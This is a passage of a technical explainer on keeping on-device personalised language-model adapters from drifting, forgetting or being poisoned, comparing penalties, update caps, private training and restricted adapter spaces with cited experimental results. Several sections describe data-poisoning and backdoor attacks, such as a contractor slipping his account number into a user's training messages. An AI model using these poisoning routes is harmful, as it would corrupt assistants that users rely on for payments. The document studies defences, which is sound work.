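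| Method | Extra storage | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the base model | None | A few small matrix products per step |
| EWC | About 2.5 MB for the importance values and the anchor | Gradients on old data after each update |
| KL penalty | Base model's probabilities, if stored | An extra run of the base model for each prompt, unless stored, plus training on any added prompts |
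| O-LoRA | About 1.3 MB per earlier update, or 460 MB after a year of nightly training | Matrix products that increase with every update |
| Scaling down | None | Test runs to choose the factor |

### Fixed and moving anchors

Suppose the device trains once a night and the value that best fits Ana's messages is always *d*. With the anchor fixed at the base model, the calculation gives the same result every night, so the weight stays at 25 per cent of *d*.

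Suppose the device resets the anchor each night to the previous night's adapter. Each update then closes a quarter of the remaining gap. No single update can go far, but after *n* rounds the weight has covered 1 − 0.75ⁿ of the original distance.

| Rounds | Anchor fixed at the base model | Anchor reset to the previous adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 25% | 76% |
| 10 | 25% | 94% |

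So a moving anchor limits how fast a weight changes, but not how far it moves in total. If the preferred value jumps at random from night to night, the anchor averages the jumps, and the weight varies by only about 38 per cent as much as the data do. Random accidents therefore mostly cancel out, while steady pressure moves the weight nearly all the way to the preferred value. Ana's move to the law firm and a contractor's messages every few days both exert steady pressure.

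A device can use both anchors. With *h* = 1, a strength of 1 toward the base model and a strength of 2 toward the previous adapter, the weight has moved 25 per cent of the way after the first night and 37.5 per cent after the second, and it never passes 50 per cent. Of the two penalties, only the one toward the base model affects that ceiling. The ceiling also depends on how the device counts its data. If it adds up the losses from ten nights of messages instead of averaging them, *h* rises from 1 to 10, and even a fixed anchor with L = 3 lets the weight move 77 per cent of the way.

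The shape of the penalty also affects drift. A squared penalty is almost flat near the anchor, so it barely resists very small moves. A penalty on the absolute size of the change, L · |x − anchor|, has the same slope at every distance from the anchor. If the data's pull on a weight is weaker than L, the weight doesn't move. If the pull is stronger, the weight moves until the remaining pull equals L, then stops. In this simple case, the adapter no longer creeps when the anchor is reset every night.

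Luo and colleagues have some evidence that this carries over to large models. They trained a model that handles images and text on five tasks in a row and, for each new task, tested penalising changes to the weights that had moved most on earlier tasks. After the fifth task, average accuracy across all five was 55.9 per cent with no penalty, 57.4 per cent with a squared penalty and 67.3 per cent with an absolute penalty. They attribute the squared penalty's weakness to small changes that accumulate across many weights. The choice of weights also mattered, since an absolute penalty on randomly chosen weights reached only 56.2 per cent.

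### EWC and O-LoRA on real writing

Kim and Kim included both methods in their test on 100 researchers' abstracts. EWC-LoRA scored 0.337 ROUGE-1 in the first period after the initial training, then 0.335, 0.328 and 0.323. Its score fell by about 4 per cent over the four periods, compared with about 12 per cent for the cumulative adapter, and stayed well above the base model's 0.298. O-LoRA started at 0.334 but dropped to 0.303 in the next period and ended at 0.299, about the same as the base model.

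On product reviews, EWC-LoRA rose from 0.304 to 0.319 and then fell to 0.312. O-LoRA stayed between 0.301 and 0.306, close to the base model.

EWC therefore seems to have slowed the decline on abstracts, but the evidence is weak. Kim and Kim don't give the penalty strengths, so a better setting might have slowed it more. They also ran EWC with only one random seed. When they repeated CAMA, which mixes old texts into each update, with different seeds on 20 users, its average score varied by 0.014, as much as EWC-LoRA lost over the four periods. CAMA's score stayed between 0.336 and 0.338 throughout the main abstract test, so on this task rehearsing old texts did at least as well as penalising movement.

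Kim and Kim suggest that this happens because methods of this kind fail to pick out the texts that reflect a real change in the writer. Other explanations are possible, but they are inferences that nobody has tested. EWC-LoRA takes its importance values from earlier periods, so it protects whatever the adapter learned then, including anything it learned by accident. If it also resets its anchor after each period, as the description suggests, there is no fixed limit on how far the adapter can move in total.

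The fall in O-LoRA's scores is harder to explain. One researcher's abstracts have much in common from year to year, so the most useful directions for a new update are probably those that the first adapter already occupies. This would explain why later updates added little, but not why the benefit of the first one, which the method is meant to preserve, vanished. From the second period on, the scores are within 0.001 of the base model's on both ROUGE measures, as if the adapter had almost stopped having an effect. The cause may be how Kim and Kim adapted a method for separate tasks to a single stream of writing.

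Both methods protect earlier personal learning, so neither is a test of a penalty toward the base model. Limiting drift from the shipped model requires a different anchor.

### Poisoned anchors in Ditto

*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) tied personal models to a shared one and tested them under attack. It used federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a server. Each device also trains a personal model, with a penalty on its squared distance from the shared model. If the penalty's strength is zero, the personal model learns only from its owner's data, and if it is very high, the personal model is a copy of the shared one.

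The attackers controlled other devices. On a task of recognising handwritten characters, accuracy on the honest devices was as follows.

| | Shared model | Own data only | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| Half of the devices train on random labels | 72.7% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| A fifth send enlarged malicious updates | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

Ditto's penalty helped while the shared model was still useful, but once the attack had badly damaged that model, Ditto did no better than training without it.

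Li and colleagues also worked out that, in a simple case where each device estimates one number and there are no attackers, the best strength is L = σ²/(nτ²). Here σ² is the noise in a single example, *n* is the number of examples, and τ² is how much people really differ. If σ² is 24 times τ², the best L for a user with eight examples is 3, which moves the model 25 per cent of the way to the user's data. With 72 examples, the best L is one third, which moves it 75 per cent of the way. A maker who sets one strength for everybody will therefore restrain the models of long-standing users too much or those of new users too little.

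In Ditto's formula, the best penalty strength also falls as attacks grow, because the attacker corrupts the anchor and the user's own data are clean. On Ana's laptop, by contrast, the base model is trustworthy and the contractor's text is in her data, so suspicion of an attack is a reason for a stronger penalty.

Ditto also gives some support to plain squared distance, the penalty that needs the least computation. Li and colleagues tried EWC and a KL penalty in its place and found no improvement. They used small image models, however, and recent work on language models gives more reason to measure drift in the model's outputs.

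### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model forgets. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The best predictor was KL(base ‖ adapted), measured on the new task. A curve fitted to it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

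In a small image network, which allowed many more comparisons, the figure was 96 per cent. Distances between weights accounted for much less there, with 34 per cent for the sum of absolute changes and 58 per cent for Fisher-weighted squared distance, the quantity that EWC penalises. Some models forgot a lot after their weights moved only slightly, while others forgot little after large movements.

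This would be very convenient for a device, which always has the new data. But Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger divergence on the new task should damage old abilities, and later studies have found weaker links between the two.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting on one dataset. On another, the correlation was often negative, meaning that more divergence went with less forgetting. Neither result is firm, because the paper had only six fine-tuned models for each combination. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) is closer to Ana's case because it tested adapters. It found a rank correlation of −0.19 between per-token divergence and the change in accuracy on older tasks, where −1 would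 mean that more divergence always went with a larger loss. The correlation was stronger, at −0.48, when divergence was measured over whole replies.

Penalising divergence may not prevent forgetting, even if divergence does predict it. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. Removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Forgetting depended on whether the model learned from its own answers. One Llama model lost 38.5 points on other tasks when trained on general-knowledge questions with another model's answers, but lost none when trained on the same questions with reinforcement learning.

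The mathematics suggests a reason why the penalty made so little difference, though this is an inference. For a reward *r*, the best model under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(r/β)

Chen and colleagues used a reward of 1 for correct answers and β = 0.05, which could multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/0.05), or about 485 million. A correct answer that the base model gave once in a million attempts could then end up with a probability of over 99 per cent, so the penalty hardly limits the shift to correct answers. It does preserve the base model's preferences among correct answers, but Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning does this without a penalty.

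For Ana, this might favour training on drafts she edited over messages she wrote from scratch, because the edited drafts are closer to the model's own text. But in these experiments an automatic check rewarded only correct answers, and Ana's hurried approval of a curt draft is a much less reliable check.

Luo and colleagues object that the usual penalty measures divergence in the wrong place. A model forgets when its behaviour changes on old tasks, and the divergence on new data says little about this unless the two kinds of data are alike. They prove a limit for the right kind of measurement:

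loss of old performance ≤ B · √( (H/2) · KL )

*B* is the range of possible scores, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on the old task. The guarantee is weak in practice. For scores between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0002 limits the loss to 0.1, but a divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of 1, the full range.

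The experimental results are less clear-cut than the argument. With a KL penalty on the current task, models of all three sizes learned new tasks less well, with no consistent benefit for old ones. At the middle size, though, final accuracy was higher with the penalty (52.2 per cent) than without it (48.5 per cent).

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also supports measuring the KL penalty on old data, where it preserves the old predictions while the model fits the new data. Luo and colleagues avoid this because privacy and cost often prevent companies from keeping old data. This is less of a problem on a personal device. Its maker can ship a few hundred public prompts to protect general abilities, and Ana's old messages are already on her laptop, so the penalty could cover her Slovene as well.

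### Wanted and unwanted changes of the same size

The formula h/(h + L) gives the same value for a change that Ana wants and a change that the contractor wants if their curvatures are equal. The contractor can also raise the curvature of his change by repeating himself.

Measuring outputs doesn't solve this, because a harmful change can be smaller than a harmless one. Suppose the penalty is the average divergence over 1,000 prompts. If Ana's adapter changes the sign-off from an even split to 90 per cent "Cheers" in all of them, the penalty is 0.37. If it inserts the contractor's account number in one, raising a token's probability from 0.001 to nearly 1, the divergence is 6.9 on that prompt but only 0.0069 on average. The penalty for the new sign-off is more than fifty times the penalty for the fraud. If none of the prompts concerns a payment, there is no penalty for the fraud.

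Even a small part of an unwanted change may do harm. Suppose the base model leaves the warning out of an answer about medicine doses 20 per cent of the time, and Ana's habit of cutting everything short would add 8 to the log-odds of leaving it out (the natural logarithm of the probability that the warning is missing divided by the probability that it is there). If a penalty cuts this increase to a quarter, the remaining 2 still raises the probability from 20 to 65 per cent. A device that always writes the likelier version would then always leave the warning out. A stronger penalty could keep the warning in, but it would also limit how well the adapter learns to write the long, formal letters that Ana needs at the law firm.

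## Limits on the size and number of updates

A penalty discourages changes to the model's weights, but a strong enough signal in the data can overcome it. An update limit rules out some changes however strongly the data support them. A limit can cap the length of a step, the number of steps, the number of weights that change or the total distance from the base model.

### A year of capped steps

In plain gradient descent, the device changes the adapter by

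change = −η · g

where η is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient. The length of *g*, written ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Gradient clipping caps this length at a limit C. If the gradient is longer, the device multiplies it by C/‖g‖, which shortens it without changing its direction. No step can then be longer than ηC.

Suppose C is 1, the learning rate is 0.0001, and the device takes 20 steps a night, or 7,300 a year. If every step points in the same direction, the adapter moves up to 7,300 × 0.0001 = 0.73 in a year. If the steps have the same length but independent random directions, it typically moves only √7,300 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0085.

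| Pressure on the adapter | After 1 night | After 30 nights | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0085 |
| One step a night in the same direction | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.0365 |
| Every step in the same direction | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Every step in the same direction, total distance capped at 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

Clipping works well against a single strange message, because a gradient of length 50 moves the adapter no further than a gradient of length 1. It works less well against the contractor who keeps writing to Ana. If his text determines just one step a night, it can move the adapter 0.0365 in a year, over four times the typical random movement from all the other steps together. Assuming the adapter has to move 0.03 to learn his bank details, he needs at least 15 nights if he controls every step and 300 if he controls one a night. The cap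 delays him but doesn't stop him, and it also makes the adapter just as slow to learn Ana's change to formal letters.

### Why Adam loosens the cap

Language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient steps. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, it moves the weight by

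change = −η · m/√v

Adam's step is proportional to *m*/√*v*, where *m* and *v* are running averages of the gradient and its square. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, *m* and √*v* both shrink tenfold and the step stays the same. Clipping that shortens all gradients by the same factor therefore has almost no effect on the step. Clipping still helps when one gradient is much larger than the rest, because that gradient would otherwise dominate both averages.

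When a weight's gradient stays about the same from step to step, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about the learning rate η. If this holds for every weight in Augenstein and colleagues' rank-4 adapter, which has 630,272 weights, one step at η = 0.0001 has a length of about 0.0001 × √630,272 = 0.079. Ten such steps, or half a night's training, move the adapter further than a year of clipped steps of plain gradient descent could.

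This comparison is a little unfair to Adam, since plain steps need a much higher learning rate to teach an adapter anything. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used plain steps to train LoRA adapters on 1,000 trivia facts. The score on those facts was 0.36 at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002, and rose above 0.5 only at 0.2. At that rate, a clipping threshold of 1 would let the adapter move a total of 1,460 in a year, so a threshold is hard to judge without knowing the learning rate. A device that uses Adam can cap the finished step instead of the gradient.

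### Capping the total distance

A cap on total distance works with any training method. After each step, the device measures how far the adapter is from the base model. If the distance exceeds *R*, the device moves the adapter straight back to the surface of a ball of radius *R* around the base model, which is called projection. With *R* = 0.1, the adapter in the example reaches the surface after 1,000 steps, or 50 nights, of steady pressure and moves no further from the base model.

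For LoRA, the distance to limit is the size of the product (α/r)BA. If this is too large, the device can scale down *B* until the product is within the limit.

An adapter at the size limit can still change direction. Because projection shrinks everything in the adapter by the same factor, the contractor's text can gradually displace Ana's own habits.

*Take Only What You Need* (2024) gives a formula that connects size with forgetting. For a LoRA update of size ‖ΔW‖,

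increase in loss on reference data ≤ G · ‖ΔW‖ + (H/2) · ‖ΔW‖²

*G* is the size of the slope of that loss before the update, and *H* limits how quickly the slope can change. A small enough update therefore can't raise the loss on the reference data by much. However, nobody knows a useful value of *H* for a large language model, so the formula shows why a cap helps but can't be used to choose the cap.

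In *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025) built the cap into the adapter itself. They compute *A* and *B* from other trainable numbers so that the product can never exceed the chosen size. To test forgetting, they trained an image model that recognised everyday objects to read house numbers. Ordinary LoRA learned the new task, but accuracy on the old one fell from around 80 per cent to below 10. An adapter capped at a tenth of the size of the original weights learned the new task about as well and kept high accuracy on the old one. On a language model with 70 billion weights, the method needed about 6 per cent more memory and 9 per cent more time than LoRA. The language experiments measured skill at mathematics and coding, not forgetting.

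Distance seems to predict forgetting less well in language models. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tracked three measures of how far the weights had moved during training. None of them noticeably separated the runs that forgot a great deal from those that did not. This is consistent with the formula, since a tiny radius would prevent both learning and forgetting, but it suggests that direction also matters at the distances where a model learns something useful. *HiP-LoRA* (2026), which combines a budget for movement with restrictions on direction, had a forgetting score of 6.9, compared with 13.6 for ordinary LoRA.

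### Smaller steps and fewer steps

Joshi and colleagues found that the learning rate had a large effect on forgetting. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, on a new task and tested it on nine older abilities, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. When the new task was using software tools, the model did best with a high learning rate and large batches. Lowering both reduced its score on that task by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 points more on the older abilities. On science questions, the settings with the best new-task score gained 2.2 points over a balanced choice but caused 7.1 points more forgetting.

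Smaller batches mean more steps over the same data, yet at low learning rates they did not seem to cause more forgetting. The size of the steps therefore mattered more than their number. The year-long example suggests a possible reason. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps reduces the random movement from 0.0085 to 0.0060 but leaves the steady movement at 0.73, so the change neither helps nor hinders a patient attacker.

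There may be no learning rate that is safe for every model and task. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of the learning rate depended on both the model and the incoming task. Joshi and colleagues did not test LoRA, but Paula and colleagues did, with cautious settings. They trained a rank-8 adapter for one pass over 500 examples per task (about 31 steps) at a learning rate of 0.00005. These limits were still too loose for Gemma 3 1B, whose average accuracy on the three tasks fell from 40 to 32 per cent after it had trained on all of them, while that of Qwen 3.5 0.8B rose from 38 to 59 per cent. Training on the last task, arithmetic, made all three of the models they tested worse at arithmetic.

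Early stopping limits the number of steps to reduce over-fitting. The device holds back a few of Ana's messages, measures the loss on them as it trains, and stops when that loss no longer falls. This would have detected the rise in perplexity that Ruan and colleagues saw after too many passes. However, early stopping limits only one training session, so a device that stops at the right moment every night can still drift over a year.

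Early stopping is also a poor defence against forgetting, because a model can lose old abilities while it is still improving at the new task. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a LoRA adapter learning mathematics did best at around the twelfth pass, by which time it had lost about 5.5 points on older material. A larger model peaked at the seventh pass, after losing about 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues also saw forgetting before performance on the new task peaked in their image model, and Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting began early in training.

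More data can also make matters worse. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that forgetting rose with the amount of data used for updates, and steeply for LoRA. The contractor's text is likely to appear in the held-back messages too. The loss on them then keeps falling as the adapter learns his bank details, so training continues.

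### Low rank

Low rank limits the variety of a change but not its size, so a rank-1 adapter can move as far as a rank-32 adapter.

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni et al., 2026) derives the exact effect of rank in a small artificial network that learns one task fully and then a second through LoRA. Higher rank improved performance on the second task only until the adapter had as many directions as the task needed, but forgetting of the first task kept growing beyond that point. If language models behave the same way, Ana's adapter should have the lowest rank that captures her habits, though the evidence beyond the theory comes from small image tests.

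Restricting updates to a low rank reduces forgetting in trained language models, but the models also learn somewhat less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared LoRA with training all the weights of a model that classifies text. LoRA forgot less but ended with an average accuracy of 59.5 per cent, against 64.5 per cent for full training. In a longer run of six tasks, LoRA's average forgetting stayed near zero for several tasks, then jumped when a new task was added, mostly because accuracy fell on one earlier task. The absence of forgetting in a device's first few months is therefore only weak evidence that its model won't forget in the months that follow.

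*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) shows that how much an adapter reduces forgetting depends on the training material. After long training on code, a model with a rank-256 adapter scored 0.617 on abilities it already had, compared with 0.545 when all the weights were trained. After training on mathematics, the scores were almost the same, at 0.616 and 0.613.

*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues that forgetting depends on how the directions used by different tasks lie relative to one another, so rank matters only in some cases. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (2024) found that rank made essentially no difference when changes to the weights were random. It did matter when the changes were trained, even with their overall size controlled, probably because training favours directions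 in which the model is unstable. So even if a device caps both the rank and the size of these changes, how much its adapter will forget remains uncertain.

### Changing only a few weights

LoRA trains few weights, but the model uses them for every token. Lin and colleagues' sparse memory fine-tuning instead changes weights that the model uses only for particular content.

The method needs a model with a memory layer, which replaces one of the usual layers with a table of a million slots. Each slot holds a list of 1,024 numbers. For every token, the model looks up the slots that best match it, 32 for each of four parallel lookups, and combines their contents. At each training step, the device ranks the slots by

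(share of this batch's lookups that went to the slot) × log( (N + 1) / (n + 1) )

where *N* is the number of batches of ordinary text in a fixed background sample and *n* is the number of those batches that used the slot. A high score means that the new material uses the slot often and ordinary text seldom does. The device trains only the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main test, and freezes everything else.

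Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then tested it on separate general-knowledge questions. Its score on these questions fell by 89 per cent after full fine-tuning, by 71 per cent with LoRA and by 11 per cent with sparse memory training, with which the model learned the new facts at least as well. The sparse method used plain gradient descent and the others used AdamW, but the model also forgot less with the sparse method when all three used AdamW. With LoRA, switching to plain gradient descent reduced forgetting too, but the model then learned fewer facts.

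The choice of slots matters as much as their number. Five hundred slots contain 512,000 trainable numbers, close to the 630,272 in the rank-4 adapter. Training every slot that the batch used caused much more forgetting, and so did choosing slots only by how often the batch used them.

The method limits the number of weights that change in one step, but not how far each of them moves. It also doesn't limit how many change over a year, since 7,300 steps of 500 slots make 3.65 million selections from a table of one million. There is no reason to expect it to keep out the contractor's account number, because a few rarely used slots can store an unusual number that appears in a recurring context without disturbing anything else.

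Phones would also need a different base model. At two bytes per number, the table takes about two gigabytes. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three layers of an existing model with memory layers. The model had half a billion weights. The replacement damaged it, and they had to retrain the new layers on at least 10,000 general examples before it could learn anything new. It then learned facts with little forgetting, whereas full training made it worse at mathematics. They did not compare it with LoRA.

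### Private training

Ordinary clipping usually applies to the average gradient of a batch, so one message with a very long gradient can still determine most of a step. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits each message separately:

1. The device computes a gradient for each message.
2. It clips each gradient to length C.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise with standard deviation σC to the total for every weight.
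4. It divides by the number of messages and takes a step.

The noise hides whether any particular message was in the data. Formally, adding or removing one message changes the probability that the resulting adapter falls in any given set by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and each further step weakens the guarantee. For Ana, this would make it less likely that a letter to one tenant reveals another's debts. Whether the noise also protects against poisoning is a separate question.

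The noise doesn't shrink when there is less data, which is a problem for a personal device. With σ = 1, C = 1, the rank-4 adapter and eight messages per step, the messages' combined contribution has a length of at most 8, while the noise typically has a length of √630,272 ≈ 794. Over 7,300 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, the noise moves the adapter by about 0.85, while perfectly consistent messages could move it by at most 0.73. With 8,000 messages per step, the noise would move it by only about 0.00085.

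The model can still learn a consistent habit despite the noise, because the noise spreads across all 630,272 dimensions and amounts to only about 0.001 in any single direction. The damage depends on how well the model tolerates small random changes in the other directions.

No published experiment seems to measure how much quality differentially private training loses when one person supplies all the data, but results from other settings suggest that the loss can be large. In *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning a Gemma model with DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 70, 10 and 30 per cent on three benchmarks. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found that private training reduced leakage, but that the loss of quality varied greatly between fine-tuning methods. Better tuning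 recovers part of the loss. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a second learning system to adjust the clipping and noise for each adapter during training, and reports 5.6 per cent higher quality on average than seven other methods.

A stronger guarantee protects everything a person has written, rather than a single message. A company can offer it for a model trained on many people, but a personal adapter can't have it, because the adapter would have to come out almost the same whether or not the device had used Ana's messages.

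### Setting a limit with little data

The maker of a device can do much of the work before shipping it, using public texts in place of Ana's. Joshi and colleagues tested two ways to reduce this work. In one, they replaced their nine tests of older abilities with three, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals. They chose the three using the science task, then found that on two other tasks these tests led to exactly the same settings as all nine.

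They also searched the settings in a simple order. They started with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate, then lowered the rate if older abilities had dropped by more than 2 points and raised it otherwise. This took four training runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting on two tasks and missed it by 2.7 points on the third.

These tests still need enough questions to detect small drops. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, its score on a 100-question test varies by about 4 points by chance, so one such test can't reliably detect a 2-point drop. Comparing the adapted and base models on the same questions removes some of this variation.

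A device can also set the limit separately for each update. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) trains a LoRA update, tests it on questions about earlier facts, and accepts it if the damage stays within a budget. Otherwise, it scales the update down until it fits, and rejects it if even a small fraction does too much harm. The budget can apply to lost accuracy, lost confidence or KL divergence. Over eight updates of Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy budget gave the best results, although Hoy and Celik's main comparison includes only the better of two evaluations for each measure.

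KL divergence still accumulated across the eight updates with all three budgets. A budget for each update has the same weakness as a cap on each step. If each update is allowed to lose 7 points compared with the one before, eight updates can lose 56. A personal device can avoid this by testing each update against the base model instead of the previous adapter.

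## Restricting what an adapter can express

An update limit restricts how far an adapter can move but lets it move in almost any direction, and a short movement may be enough to store a contractor's account number. Another way to protect an adapter is to restrict the directions. The maker prepares a set of building blocks before shipping the device, and Ana's data decide only how much of each block goes into her adapter:

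adapter = M + c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + … + c_K D_K

*M* is a fixed starting adapter, the *D*s are the building blocks, and the device learns only the coefficients *c*. Suppose one block makes letters shorter, a second makes them more formal and a third makes them warmer. Ana's edits might set the coefficients to 0.8, 0 and −0.2, and her move to the law firm might change them to −0.5, 0.9 and −0.2. However often the contractor writes to her, the adapter can't learn his account number unless some mixture of the three blocks produces it.

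An adapter can store a 15-digit account number only if some setting of its coefficients makes the model write those digits. Having few coefficients does not rule this out, because the number contains about 50 bits of information and eight two-byte coefficients can hold 128.

The idea of restricting what an adapter can express is older than LoRA. *Incremental Learning Through Deep Adaptation* (2017) built each new filter (a small block of weights) as a linear combination of the existing filters in the same layer, and acknowledged that this could severely limit what the network learned.

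### Mixtures of trusted adapters

Polly (2026), in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express*, designed a restriction of this kind specifically against poisoning. It works in three steps.

1. The maker collects adapters that people trained for legitimate tasks. Polly used 196 public LoRA adapters for flan-t5-large, an open Google model with about 0.8 billion weights.
2. The maker works out the main directions in which these adapters differ. All the mixtures of 196 adapters fill a space of at most 195 dimensions, and Polly kept 128 coordinates.
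3. The device computes the loss and its gradient as usual but changes only those 128 coordinates.

The third step still needs backpropagation through the whole model, so it saves little memory. If each direction takes up as much space as Augenstein and colleagues' rank-4 adapter, the device also has to store about 160 megabytes of building blocks, plus 256 bytes for Ana's own part.

On clean classification data, training 128 coordinates worked as well as training a full LoRA adapter with the same data and number of steps. Polly then inverted the labels in the training data. Ordinary LoRA learned the inversion, and its exactly correct answers fell to 3 to 26 per cent. The adapter restricted to 128 coordinates still got 62 to 96 per cent exactly correct on tasks similar to those in the pool.

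A harder test used a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The attacker knew about the restriction and searched for the best attack within it. When the target behaviour was unlike anything in the pool, the attack succeeded 8 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent against ordinary LoRA. When the target behaviour matched something many adapters in the pool already did, the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Polly says this suggests that the protection depends on how close the attacker's goal is to the pool, but notes that two tasks are too few to establish it.

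It is unclear which of these two results better describes the contractor's attack. His particular account number is probably unlike anything in the pool. But an assistant that drafts payment instructions must be able to include account numbers, so most of what he wants it to do is ordinary behaviour. The experiments used one model, and the main experiments had short answers that were either right or wrong, so they are a weak guide to drafting letters.

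The restriction can also help detect corrupted data. The adapter couldn't fit such data, so its training loss was about 120 times as high as on clean data. A device could stop an update when the loss is that high. However, a high loss only means that the data don't fit the pool. Ana's Slovene might also produce a high loss if nobody in the pool wrote Slovene, while an attack that resembles common behaviour could fit well and go undetected.

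### Generating an adapter in one pass

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. Augenstein and colleagues designed theirs so that a phone never has to compute a gradient:

1. The phone joins a user's examples, up to eight in their tests, into one long text. Each example consists of a request and the answer the user wanted.
2. The language model on the phone reads the text with a special adapter attached, which the maker trained to tell users apart. The phone averages the results over all the tokens to get a single list of numbers describing the user.
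3. For each matrix *A* and *B* in the new LoRA adapter, a small network reduces this list to 16 numbers and then expands them into the matrix.
4. The phone attaches the new adapter to the base model. It can then delete the hypernetwork's extra parts, which take up about 28 megabytes for a rank-4 adapter at two bytes per weight.

The 16 numbers act much like the coefficients in the formula above, and the building blocks are matrices that the hypernetwork learned during its own training, which takes place off the phone. The hypernetwork generates an adapter from some of a person's texts, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the adapter's loss on that person's other texts. After training on thousands of people, the hypernetwork produces the kinds of adapter that suited them.

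This design makes it easier to remove the effect of a bad example, an advantage that Augenstein and colleagues don't discuss. The adapter depends only on the examples used to generate it, so if Ana finds the contractor's message among them, she can remove it and generate a new adapter that the message doesn't affect. With gradient training, she would have to restore a version from before the message arrived and repeat every later update.

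### Who benefits from a generated adapter

Google's comparison tested models on writing an Amazon review, a Reddit post from its summary, and the title of a scholarly article. These tasks had 512, 640 and 2,496 test users, respectively, none of whom had contributed to the training. The base models were Gemma 3 1B and an older Gemma model labelled 2B, each with adapters of rank 4 and 32.

Augenstein and colleagues compared three ways to improve on one common LoRA adapter trained on many users: putting the user's examples in the prompt of a model trained to use them, training the common adapter further on those examples, and generating an adapter with the hypernetwork. The table gives the share of users whose ROUGE-1 score was higher than with the common adapter, as a range across the two models and two ranks.

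| Task | Examples in the prompt | Separately trained adapter | Generated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 37–61% | 56–60% | 70–87% |
| Reddit posts | 3–50% | 50–60% | 76–83% |
| Article titles | 43–48% | 49–50% | 51–55% |

If a method had no effect, random variation would still improve the score for about half of the users. Separate training therefore produced no visible improvement on titles, and the hypernetwork produced little. A title depends mostly on what the article is about, which may leave little room for personal style.

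The average gains over the common adapter are small, even where most users benefit. On reviews with Gemma 3 1B at rank 4, the common adapter raised ROUGE-1 from 23.1 to 33.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Separate training raised it to 33.3 and the hypernetwork to 34.1.

The comparison is also weak evidence of how well gradient training would work with more data. Each separately trained adapter had only eight examples, while the hypernetwork had already learned from 9,682 to 14,745 other users, depending on the task. This is a reasonable test for a new phone, but Ana will have hundreds of messages by the end of her first year.

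Some of the generated adapters improved ROUGE without improving the loss. On Reddit posts with Gemma 3 1B at rank 32, the hypernetwork improved ROUGE-1 for 83 per cent of users but the loss for only 5 per cent. A device that accepted an adapter only when it lowered the loss on held-back messages would have rejected nearly all of them. The hypernetwork's training probably explains much of this difference. The main version learned to imitate the model that reads examples in its prompt. Another version dropped the imitation and penalised the absolute size of the 16 numbers, which encourages the hypernetwork to use fewer building blocks. For the same model and task, that version improved ROUGE-1 for 73 per cent of users and the loss for over 90 per cent.

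To check that the user's own examples mattered, Augenstein and colleagues gave the hypernetwork another user's examples instead. On reviews, ROUGE-1 at rank 4 fell from 34.1 to 31.9, which is worse than the common adapter, and the loss got worse for every user. Roughly the same thing would happen if a colleague borrowed Ana's laptop and wrote all eight examples. The drafts would suit her less well than if the device had learned nothing, but they would still be much better than the plain base model's. These were honest examples from another reviewer, and someone who chose examples to do harm might do much worse. Nobody has published a test of that on this system.

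### Carrying a record between updates

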